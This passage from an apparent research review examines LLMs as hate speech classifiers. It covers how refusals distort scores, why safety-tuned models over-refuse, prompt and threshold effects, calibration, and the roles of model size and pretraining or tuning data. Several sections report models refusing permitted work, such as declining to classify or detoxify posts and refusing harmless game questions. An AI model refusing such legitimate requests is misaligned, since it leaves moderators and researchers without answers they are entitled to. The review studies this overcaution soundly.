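A refusal is a different failure from a false alarm because the model gives no verdict. Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, found that Llama-2-7B-chat declined most requests to classify posts, including Bengali posts that they had translated into English. On the Bengali set, its F1 averaged over both classes was 34%, about what a program would get by giving every text the same label. Such a score is almost no evidence of whether the model could recognise hate speech.

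Models also sometimes refuse to make hate speech less hateful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models toxic posts from three English datasets and asked them to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include partial refusals, in which a model did the rewrite but added a moral lecture, so the rate of outright refusals was lower.

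No model was consistently the most cautious. Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on one dataset, at 3.7%, and the highest on HateXplain, at 32.5%. HateXplain contains many more names of groups, which Im and colleagues think explains the difference. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the original data. The ratio was 1.49 for posts about religion and 0.81 for posts about gender and sex.

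The refused posts were also generally more toxic than average, according to an automatic scorer. This suggests that the models often detected the toxicity and refused because of it. They wrongly treated a request to clean up hate speech as a request to produce it.

### How to score a refusal

The rule for counting refusals can affect a result more than the choice of model. Suppose a model receives 500 hateful and 500 harmless texts, and refuses to judge 100 of the hateful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. It flags 360 of the remaining 400 hateful texts and clears 405 of the remaining 450 harmless ones.

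| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Count them as "hateful" | 86.5% | 92% | 19% | 2.3 |
| Count them as errors | 76.5% | 72% | 19% | 1.5 |

The model's accuracy is 90% (765 of 850) if the researchers exclude refusals, and 86.5% (865 of 1,000) or 76.5% (765 of 1,000) under the other two rules. A model that never refuses and gets 88% right would score lower than this one under the first rule but higher under the other two.

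Dropping refusals measures how good the model's verdicts are when it gives them, but it inflates the score of a model that refuses the hardest texts. Counting refusals as errors measures how useful the model is to a moderator who needs an answer every time. Counting them as "hateful" makes some sense here, because two thirds of the refused texts were hateful, but it nearly doubles the false-alarm rate. It is safest to report refusals separately for hateful and harmless texts, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

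Studies in related areas often exclude refusals from their data. In an experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited social media posts but refused to edit some offensive ones. The researchers removed those cases to avoid biasing their results. But if models refuse the most offensive posts, removing the refusals leaves a milder set than the original.

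Detecting refusals is also error-prone. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and treated any response under 50 characters as a refusal, except for numerical ratings, which are one character long. In a toxicity test, the length rule would count every plain "Yes" or "No" as a refusal. The phrase search could also misclassify a valid verdict that quotes a post beginning "I can't stand these people".

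### Why tuned models refuse harmless requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues thought Llama 2 had become too sensitive to particular words. It fully refused 24 of their 25 questions about violent or criminal acts in safe settings such as video games, including one about how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*. It usually recognised that the setting was a game but refused anyway.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation of why models refuse harmless requests. Harmful training requests also contain harmless phrases, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video" in a request for help with a fake testimonial video. If developers train the model to refuse the whole request, it may learn to associate these phrases with refusal too. The researchers call them refusal triggers.

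To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. They then trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse the original requests, using the combined loss

loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. With α = 1 it refused all of them, but this proves little, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything. With α = 0.2 it refused 71% of the rewrites but only 45% of looser paraphrases that had less in common with the original requests. This result is more informative, and it fits the explanation that the model refuses harmless requests more often when they are closer to harmful ones from its training.

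The remedy Xue and colleagues tested also supports this explanation. They first used about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless half of the training data, and the model refused 57% of a set of ordinary user questions and 96% of a set of school maths problems. When they instead used just 248 harmless requests built from the refusal triggers, these rates fell to 21% and 1%. But on one set of harmful requests, the share that got past the model's refusals rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

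Maths problems have little in common with requests for fake testimonials, so shared cues can't be the whole explanation. The training probably also made the model more likely to refuse in general.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why models refuse such requests even when the training data include correct, helpful answers to similar ones. Take a harmless request that looks risky, and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful requests changes m by about

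change in m ≈ η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. Each g is a gradient, which lists how much a slight change in each of the model's weights would change the loss. g_refuse is the gradient for refusing the harmless request, g_help is for answering it, and g_harm is for refusing harmful requests. If g_harm is more closely aligned with g_refuse than with g_help, each step towards refusing harmful requests also pushes the model towards refusing the harmless one.

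Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat. The gradients for different harmful requests were also similar to one another, so their effects added up over training, while the gradients for harmless requests that only looked risky pointed in more varied directions.

In the study's plots of the model's internal activations, harmful requests and risky-looking harmless ones were easy to tell apart at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so the overlap does not show that the model had lost the distinction. Other research has found separate internal signals for harm and refusal.

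Both teams studied how models respond to requests rather than how they judge other people's writing. Refusal triggers could explain over-flagging only if the same cues also made the model more likely to answer "Yes, this is toxic". That is possible, but neither experiment tested it.

### Can a different prompt or cut-off repair over-flagging?

Some over-flagging may come only from a low threshold, which a developer can raise. If so, raising it should reduce false alarms without a matching loss of recall.

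In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, flagged 22.3% of a set of comments when it used its own cut-off. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.24 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had it rate comments from 0 to 100 and set the cut-off so that it flagged as many comments as the human labellers did. It now flagged 7.5%, and kappa rose to 0.31. Choosing the cut-off from 500 labelled comments worked about as well.

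The change of rating scale may account for some of this improvement. A better threshold removed most of the excess flags, but a kappa of 0.31 is still low, so Haiku is still not a good judge of these comments.

In Hu's tests, much of Llama-3.1-8B's over-flagging came from the layout of the question, in which option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters and, separately, reworded the instructions. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, followed by the share of harmful items that Llama missed.

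| Dataset | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Ethics | 100% / 0% | 42% / 17% | 93% / 3% |
| WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 36% / 12% | 45% / 24% |

On XSTest, swapping the two option letters removed about two thirds of Llama's false alarms and lowered recall by only three points. On WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, false alarms and misses both fell, and d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.5. Llama could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than its original answers suggested. It still over-flagged after the swap, so a preference for option A explains only part of the problem.

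OLMo-2-7B changed even more. On Ethics, a set of moral and immoral actions, it flagged 3% of the moral actions with the original letters and 73% after the swap, while the share of immoral actions it missed fell from 80% to 2%. Its d′ was between 1.0 and 1.4 both times. Testing only one version of the prompt would have made OLMo look either far too lenient or far too strict.

A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can also change how cautious a model is. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, full refusals of their safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a safety prompt to Mistral's model raised full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. Neither change altered the model's weights, so at least some of the caution that people attribute to training comes from the prompt.

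Adding definitions is a less reliable fix. When Prome and colleagues tested Llama 2, adding a definition of hate speech raised the average F1 across four languages only from 35% to 36%. Defining non-hateful speech as well raised it to 43%, which was still poor.

Wang and Song gave their four models HateCheck's definition of hate speech. Without it, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than identical statements about other groups. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it only reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Hy4 also missed more hateful statements about immigrants when given the definition, which does not mention immigration status.

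### Confidence and recalibration

Moderators could tolerate some false alarms if models' confidence scores showed which answers were likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, counting how often its answers agreed across several runs, and reading the probability it assigned to the answer word.

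None of the methods worked well on the harder texts. Llama 2 usually stated a confidence of 70% to 80% whether a dataset was easy or hard. It may have copied the labelled examples in its prompt, which showed confidences between 60% and 90%. On Latent Hatred, the probability of the answer word was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.89 on the easier ToxiGen texts.

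A model can also have a small calibration error even when its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Mixtral's answer probabilities on Latent Hatred were mostly between 50% and 70%, close to its overall accuracy of 61%, so its calibration error was small. But its confidence was hardly better than Llama 2's at showing which answers were wrong.

The six open chat models in Hu's main comparison were all overconfident. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the two answers by a constant T:

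new log-odds = log[P(flag) / P(do not flag)] / T

Dividing a model's log-odds by a number T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. Hu chose T separately for each model from labelled items, which cut the calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. This removed no false alarms, because positive log-odds stay positive when divided by T, and the text stays flagged. To change the verdicts, a developer has to move the cut-off, for example by subtracting a constant from the log-odds. This would reduce false alarms but miss more toxic texts, and the trade-off is worthwhile only if the model's scores separate toxic from non-toxic texts well.

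Another option is human review of uncertain cases, which helps some models much more than others. If people checked the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4%, compared with 17.3% for all items. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate on the other half would still be 33.2%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

Newer models also differ in how well their stated confidence separates correct verdicts from mistakes. Wang and Song found that GLM's did this well on HateCheck, with an AUROC of 0.925, while MiniMax's scored 0.778. MiniMax's stated confidence was at least 90% in 84% of its errors, so a moderator who reviewed only the verdicts below that level would miss most of its mistakes.

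## Do model size and pretraining data explain the differences?

Larger models usually recognise toxic text better than smaller ones from the same family, and pretraining on more toxic text also improves recognition. Both effects occur without RLHF. On some tasks, increasing model size beyond about eight billion parameters helps little, but in languages that small models handle badly, it keeps helping well beyond that. The evidence on pretraining data is stronger in one respect, because researchers changed the data themselves instead of comparing finished models. But most of the effects they found were small, and they probably don't explain why Falcon did so much worse than Llama 2 on HateCheck.

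### Larger and smaller models from one family

Models in the same family usually have similar training data and tuning, so comparing sizes within a family removes many of the differences that complicate a comparison between, say, GPT-3.5 and Falcon. *AfriHate* allows two such comparisons. It contains tweets in 15 African languages, and native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, abusive or neutral. The researchers tried five prompts on each model and averaged the results. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

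| Model | No examples | Five examples | Twenty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.6 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.3 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5 | 55.2 | 57.1 |

Without examples, the larger model in each family scores nearly twice as high as the smaller one. But picking one of the three labels at random would score about 30, so the smaller models did worse than guessing and the larger ones only a little better. InkubaLM, with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 20.6, about the same as Gemma 2 9B.

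Gemma 2 9B was right on only 16% of Somali tweets. Scores this low suggest a problem with the answers rather than with recognition. Hateful tweets are the rarest of the three kinds in the Somali data, so the model probably either called nearly everything hateful or often failed to give a usable answer. *AfriHate* gives only the names and sizes of the Gemma and Llama models, not whether they were base or chat-tuned versions. If they were base models, they could easily have had trouble with the answer format.

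Five examples removed most of the gap between the larger and smaller Gemma models, reducing it from about 15 points to 4.5, and twenty reduced it to 2.5. Llama's gap fell only from 17 points with no examples to 14 with twenty. This may be partly because the larger Llama is nearly nine times the size of the smaller one, compared with three times for Gemma.

Other comparisons also tend to favour the larger model. *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), which describes an entry in a Bengali hate speech competition, reports scores that rose clearly with size among Qwen3 models. Scores varied much less among OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, which all did worse than the best Qwen3 models.

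*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) covers a related task, judging replies that people write to challenge hate speech. When Llama and Qwen 2.5 models compared two replies, the larger model agreed more closely with the reference labels in 39 of 48 matched tests. When they rated one reply at a time, the larger model was ahead in 14 tests and behind in 3, but the difference was not statistically significant in either model family.

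### Where the gains flatten

*Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tested Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters zero-shot on several kinds of extreme speech. The table gives F1 scores for two of these kinds, derogatory and exclusionary speech.

| Model | Derogatory | Exclusionary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.7 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 26.1 |
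| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.5 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 36.6 |

On derogatory speech, going from one billion parameters to three billion raised the F1 score by 14 points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion raised it by 1.5. Every model did badly on exclusionary speech, including GPT-4o, and the three-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the smallest one. The difficulty of the category mattered far more than model size. A change in classification threshold could account for some of the variation in F1 scores. The Llama models also come from three different releases, so their tuning was not quite the same.

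AUROC better measures how well a model separates toxic from non-toxic text, and it also rises slowly with model size in this range. In Girón and colleagues' zero-shot HateCheck results, more than doubling the size of Gemma 3 added 0.025 to AUROC, and more than tripling the size of Mistral added 0.042. Azmat and colleagues found a larger average gain from tuning, 0.15, though on other tests. Results for OpenAI's models on Reddit, Twitter and 4chan comments also varied little from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *Optimus*, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat beat the 70-billion one.

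Size helps much more in some languages than in others. These are macro-F1 scores from *AfriHate* for the two Llama models with twenty examples:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 29.1 | 56.4 | 27 |
| Somali | 30.3 | 51.8 | 22 |
| Xhosa | 27.8 | 40.3 | 13 |
| Swahili | 69.4 | 77.7 | 8 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 55.4 | 63.2 | 8 |
| Algerian Arabic | 57.9 | 63.8 | 6 |

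The gain from the larger model was smallest where the small model already did reasonably well. In Zulu and Somali, the small model probably could barely interpret the tweets, and much of the gain may therefore have come from better comprehension of the language rather than better recognition of hateful content.

Even the large Llama did poorly in Xhosa, although the labels could be learned. AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model whose pretraining included all 15 languages, scored above 80 in Xhosa after training on the labelled tweets. *AfriHate* also reports results for AfriBERTa, whose pretraining did not include Arabic script. It scored 30 in Algerian Arabic, half the score of AfroXLMR, a related model trained on the same tweets. A gap in pretraining can therefore lower a model's score more than any difference in size in the table.

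### Taking toxic text out

If coverage of a language matters this much, coverage of toxic text might matter too. Even before chat models became common, researchers had reason to think that pretraining teaches models something about toxicity. In 2021, Schick, Udupa and Schütze proposed self-debiasing. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a technique that relies on what a pretrained model already knows about toxicity to make the model's output less toxic.

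Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how much of this knowledge depends on toxic text in the pretraining data. They started from two public collections, C4 (a 2019 snapshot of the web) and the Pile (web pages, books, code, legal documents and other sources). They scored every document with Perspective, from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and made several versions of each collection by removing documents that scored above different thresholds. For C4 they also made an "inverse" version by removing the least toxic documents. They then pretrained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version.

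These were base models with no RLHF. To measure recognition, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each one on labelled examples from a toxicity dataset and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. They used three datasets with different ideas of toxicity:

- Social Bias Frames, for offensive posts, including ones that only imply a stereotype
- ToxiGen, for subtle toxicity about minority groups
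- DynaHate, for hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, with separate test sets from its third and fourth rounds

All the models had the same fine-tuning, so a consistent difference between them should come from pretraining. These are the AUROC values for C4, with the average change relative to the unfiltered version:

| Documents removed | C4 kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Average change |
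|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.857 | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.842 | – |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.877 | 0.834 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.828 | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.819 | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.821 | 0.756 | −5.2% |

The models became worse at identifying toxic text as more of it was removed from their pretraining data. Most of the losses were under 2%, and even the strictest filter barely affected ToxiGen scores. DynaHate scores fell much more, with a drop from 0.842 to 0.756 in the fourth round. On the Pile, the strictest filter removed about 40% of the data, but the average loss was only 2.7%.

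These are AUROC values, so the losses can't come from a model just becoming more reluctant to call text toxic. The same filters also made the models write less toxic text, and the strictest filter on C4 cut a combined measure of toxic output by 52%. Filtering for cleaner output may therefore weaken a model's ability to detect abuse, and Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to anyone who mainly wants to detect it.

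### Less toxic text, or just less text?

The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, and most of that text was probably not abusive, because Perspective scores are imperfect and a cut-off of 0.3 catches many ordinary documents. The filtered models also did 2.7% worse on average at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Some of the fall in toxicity recognition could therefore come from training on less varied text.

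The study's other experiments suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The inverse filter removed 8% of C4 and recognition improved. Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for quality, keeping text that resembled books and Wikipedia. The strictest of these filters removed more than half the data, yet recognition rose by 1.8%.

Another experiment removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Removing books, which made up 7% of the data, lowered recognition by 1.3%. Removing code and mathematics, which made up 19%, raised it slightly. Books were the most toxic source by Perspective's scores, but they were also among the best written, so removing them could have lowered recognition for either reason.

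A more direct control would remove the same amount of harmless text at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports such an experiment on very small models. Removing all toxic sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, slightly reduced general performance and significantly reduced social bias. Removing as many non-toxic sentences reduced performance equally but reduced bias less. The loss of performance therefore came from having less data, and the larger fall in bias came from removing toxic text specifically. The experiment measured bias rather than recognition, but the same control would have made Longpre and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

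Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues planned their experiments without the many repetitions that are common with cheaper models. They report two sets of results for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. The average is almost the same in both, but the Social Bias Frames score is 0.912 in one and 0.931 in the other. That difference is larger than the drop on this dataset with any of the C4 toxicity filters, and almost as large as the gain with the inverse filter. The large drop on DynaHate and the steady decline in the average are much harder to attribute to chance.

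### Putting more toxic text in

Li and colleagues instead added toxic text. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share went from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice. Every version had the same amount of C4, so adding toxic posts did not reduce the amount of clean text.

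To test recognition, they showed the base models four labelled examples and asked whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, yes or no. They did no fine-tuning, so this is closer to how people use chat models as classifiers. Detection improved consistently as the 4chan share rose, up to 25%. General knowledge changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

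This result has two weaknesses. The versions trained on more 4chan posts were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts on MMLU but do not report doing so for ToxiGen. And because the answers were only yes or no, some of the improvement could come from a change in how often the models answered "yes".

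Their work on internal activations helps with the second gap. They trained a probe on each attention head (the parts of the model that combine information from different words) to predict whether people had rated a ToxiGen statement as toxic. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the model without 4chan text. The difference was small but statistically clear, and the 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy. A habit of favouring yes or no would not affect these probes, because they don't use the model's answers.

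### Why toxic data might help

Li and colleagues explain the improvement through entanglement. A network has to store far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here v_i is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the directions for toxicity and informal language overlapped heavily, for example, a classifier that relied on the toxicity direction could confuse the two.

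They tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, each a short pattern of symbols. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)] = √[8 / 44] ≈ 0.43

In practice, entanglement was typically about 0.8. It was higher for one group of patterns when that group was rare in the training data, but fell towards the average for the others as the researchers added more examples.

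The toy model shows that rare features can become entangled, but its patterns are unrelated to toxicity. In the Olmo models, Li and colleagues inferred entanglement from the better probes rather than measuring it directly, and a probe can improve for other reasons.

### When more toxic data stopped helping

The paper's best-known figure, 10% toxic data, is about controlling what a model writes. Li and colleagues steered models by pushing their activations away from toxicity as they generated text. Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 0 to 100 scale. With strong steering, it scored 2.6 against the clean model's 19.8. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but even weak steering lowered its toxicity score to 16.3 with little loss of that ability.

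Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Recognition had no such turning point within the range Li and colleagues tested.

Toxic pretraining data also made preference training more effective. After DPO, the clean model's toxicity score was 38.9, while the model with 10% 4chan data scored 27.5. Pretraining data and preference training may therefore not be independent explanations for good recognition, since preference training may work better on a base model that already distinguishes toxic text well. This experiment measured only what the models wrote after DPO, so it doesn't show whether DPO improved recognition further.

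### Would the effects be larger in bigger models?

Both experiments used models with one or two billion parameters, much smaller than people would normally choose for moderation. A larger model might need less toxic text because it learns more from each example. But it might also learn distinctions that a small model misses, in which case filtering would do more damage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence for the second possibility, although they filtered medical text rather than toxic text. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering was more effective in larger models. At the largest size, a filtered model would take about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered one on medical text.

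Toxicity may be harder to filter out of pretraining data than medicine. A model needs specific facts to answer a medical question, but it can learn a lot about insults from novels, news reports and arguments that no filter would catch. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still align filtered models on medical topics. This makes it less certain that safety tuning requires pretraining on a lot of toxic text.

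Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on thousands of labelled examples, which could have taught the models some of what the filter had removed and made the filter look less harmful than it would in a zero-shot test. They expected their results to carry over to prompting but did not check. The Olmo experiment provides some support for that expectation, since detection with only four examples also depended on toxic data.

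### Llama 2 and Falcon

Kumarage and colleagues gave Meta's unfiltered data as one reason Llama 2 beat Falcon on HateCheck. In *Llama 2*, Meta says it did no additional filtering so that the model would suit more tasks; for example, "it can be better used for hate speech classification". Meta also wanted to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, and to make safety tuning work with fewer examples.

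Even so, Meta found little toxic text in the data. A classifier gave about 0.2% of English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If those documents are of average length, the two trillion training tokens could still include around four billion tokens of toxic text. The most toxic Olmo model was trained on a similar amount, although 4chan posts made up a much larger share of its data.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach to filtering Falcon's web corpus. The researchers blocked 4.6 million web domains and scored other addresses for suspicious words, mainly to exclude fraudulent and adult sites, including violent ones. They then removed non-English pages, spam and duplicates. Because machine-learned filters can introduce biases, they used them only to identify the language. Using Perspective, they found RefinedWeb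 to be "about as toxic as The Pile".

Falcon's developers therefore did not systematically remove toxic text either. The site filter may have excluded some hateful pages, but there is no sign of a large difference in toxic content between the two models' data. The published figures cannot settle whether there is one. Meta used a different classifier from Perspective and averaged its scores over the lines of each document, so a few abusive comments would barely raise a long page's score. When Longpre and colleagues removed Pile documents that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, they lost 19% of the data, almost a hundred times the share that Meta found with the same nominal cut-off.

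The size of the gap is also hard to explain by filtering. Llama 2 was good at telling HateCheck's hateful sentences from its harmless ones, while Falcon could not tell them apart at all. Yet models trained on C4 with the strictest filter still had an AUROC of at least 0.756 on every test after fine-tuning.

A simpler explanation is that Falcon was a weaker model in general. In Meta's tests of the base versions, Llama 2 scored 45.3% on MMLU and Falcon 26.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On reading comprehension, Llama 2 scored 61.3 and Falcon 36.0. A model that struggles to answer questions about a passage may well struggle to judge whether a sentence is hateful, whatever its pretraining data contained. The 40-billion-parameter Falcon would be a useful test because it was also trained on RefinedWeb but scored 55.4% on MMLU. If it did well on HateCheck, a lack of toxic text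 in RefinedWeb could hardly explain the smaller model's failure.

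## Does it matter what the tuning data teaches?

The content of the tuning data seems to matter more than the number of RLHF rounds. Training on labelled hate speech improves classification a lot, even in models that have already had full chat tuning, while training on people's general preferences does not reliably do the same. In the closest thing to a before-and-after test of RLHF, the model stayed about as good at telling hateful uses of a word from harmless ones, but became much less likely to label any use hateful.

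### What three tuned models were taught

Llama-2-Chat, Falcon-7B-instruct and Flan-T5 all count as instruction-tuned, but their developers taught them very different things.

For much of Llama-2-Chat's safety data, Meta had annotators write prompts meant to make the model misbehave. The prompts covered crime, unqualified advice, and hateful and harmful activities such as discrimination and self-harm. The annotators disguised some prompts with role play, false premises or misspellings, and they also wrote safe responses for the supervised stage. Meta trained its safety reward model on its own safety comparisons and on Anthropic's comparisons of harmful and harmless responses, with about 10% helpfulness comparisons mixed in.

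One of Meta's methods may have taught the model to sort requests by type. Meta sometimes told the model which category of risk a prompt belonged to, such as misinformation, and gave it a template for a safe response. It then trained the model to give the same response without the hint. To do that consistently, the model has to work out the category from the prompt alone. This gives it practice at recognising risky requests, though not hateful posts.

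Meta also varied the amount of safety data, training six versions of Llama 2 on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. Versions trained on more safety data got higher scores from the safety reward model for their responses to risky prompts, while helpfulness scores stayed level. The training method was the same each time, so the difference in safety scores came from the data. But Meta tested only how the six versions responded to prompts, not how well they could classify text.

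Falcon-7B-instruct had no comparable training. Hugging Face's *falcon 7b instruct* model card lists 250 million tokens of tuning data. About 65% came from Baize, a set of conversations in which ChatGPT played both the user and the assistant. Another 30% came from two general instruction collections, GPT4All and GPTeacher, and the last 5% was web text. The card lists no safety data and no human preference comparisons.

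This could explain Falcon's failure on HateCheck, but so could its weak base model. Vicuna was also trained on conversations with ChatGPT, yet its 13-billion-parameter version had a d′ of 1.6 on the offensive exchanges in *Optimus*. A model can therefore recognise a fair amount of abuse without dedicated safety data.

Flan-T5 is a family of Google models tuned on a collection of language tasks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, describe 1,836 tasks with about 15 million examples and no human feedback. They also tuned the same three-billion-parameter base model separately on several older collections. Its zero-shot accuracy on MMLU ranged from 35.6% with one older collection, Super-Natural Instructions, to 50.3% with the full Flan collection. Some of that gain came from a better mix of prompt formats, but the difference shows how much supervised data can change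 a model without RLHF.

### When "zero-shot" does not mean untrained

Flan-T5's training also included labelled examples of toxic text. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested Flan-T5, Llama 3 and Mistral zero-shot on HateCheck and two other hate speech datasets. They note that Flan-T5 had trained on other hate speech and toxicity datasets, but not on these three. They found no clear information about whether Llama 3 or Mistral had trained on any of these datasets.

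Flan-T5 was tuned on labelled posts before it was tested zero-shot on hate speech, so its score is more comparable to that of a trained classifier on a new dataset than to that of a model relying on general knowledge. If it outperforms a model without such training, that doesn't show that its architecture, or instruction tuning in general, is better for the task.

This may explain why the small Flan-T5-Base beat the much larger Llama 3 in *Hate Personified*, with far fewer invalid answers.

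Training on one kind of question doesn't always help a model answer another. In *Optimus*, Flan-T5 had a d′ of only 0.5 when asked whether a conversation was safe to continue. OPT-IML had a d′ of 0.3, although Longpre and colleagues say its tuning collection also contained most of the tasks in earlier collections. Both models may have learned to answer toxicity questions in the form used in training, without learning to connect abuse with the word "safe".

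Newer models may have had similar practice. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) mentions that Tulu 3, a public collection of tuning data, has a Flan subset containing Super-Natural Instructions tasks. Meta also started Llama 2's supervised tuning with Flan data, but got better results when it set aside millions of third-party examples and used its own. It is unclear whether the released chat models learned from any of the Flan toxicity tasks. If they did, some of Llama 2's success on HateCheck could come from labelled examples rather than RLHF.

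### Training directly on the task

*From Specialization to Generalization* provides the best recent measure of what task data can do. The researchers turned 36 English hate speech datasets into about 650,000 question-and-answer examples and used them to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been instruction-tuned.

They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. For each dataset, they compared the model's scores before the extra training, after training on all the other datasets ("leave-one-out"), and after training on all the datasets, including that dataset's training examples. Most scores are macro-F1.

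| Task | Zero-shot | Leave-one-out | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18: misogynous or not | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS: sexist or not | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HASOC19: hateful or offensive, or neither | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval19: hateful or not | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| OffensEval20: offensive or not | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| HateXplain: hateful, offensive or normal | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
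| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Full training added 20 points on average. Only six came from training on other datasets, and the other 14 required examples from the dataset itself. If the model had simply become better at recognising hate, more of the gain would have come from the other datasets. Much of the improvement probably came from learning how each group of annotators applied its categories.

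In HatEval19, for example, one of a pair of questions is whether a post is targeted. HatEval19's guidelines count only posts aimed at an individual as targeted, while other datasets also count posts aimed at groups. The model's score fell from 33.3 to 29.3 after training on the other datasets, then rose to 80.0 when it could learn from HatEval19's own examples.

For the first five tasks in the table, the model only has to decide whether a post is abusive in some way. The average F1 score on these tasks rises from 67.4 to 73.2 with leave-one-out training and to 78.2 with full training, so the gain in basic recognition is closer to 11 points than 20. Even that may overstate the improvement, because a better threshold alone can raise F1.

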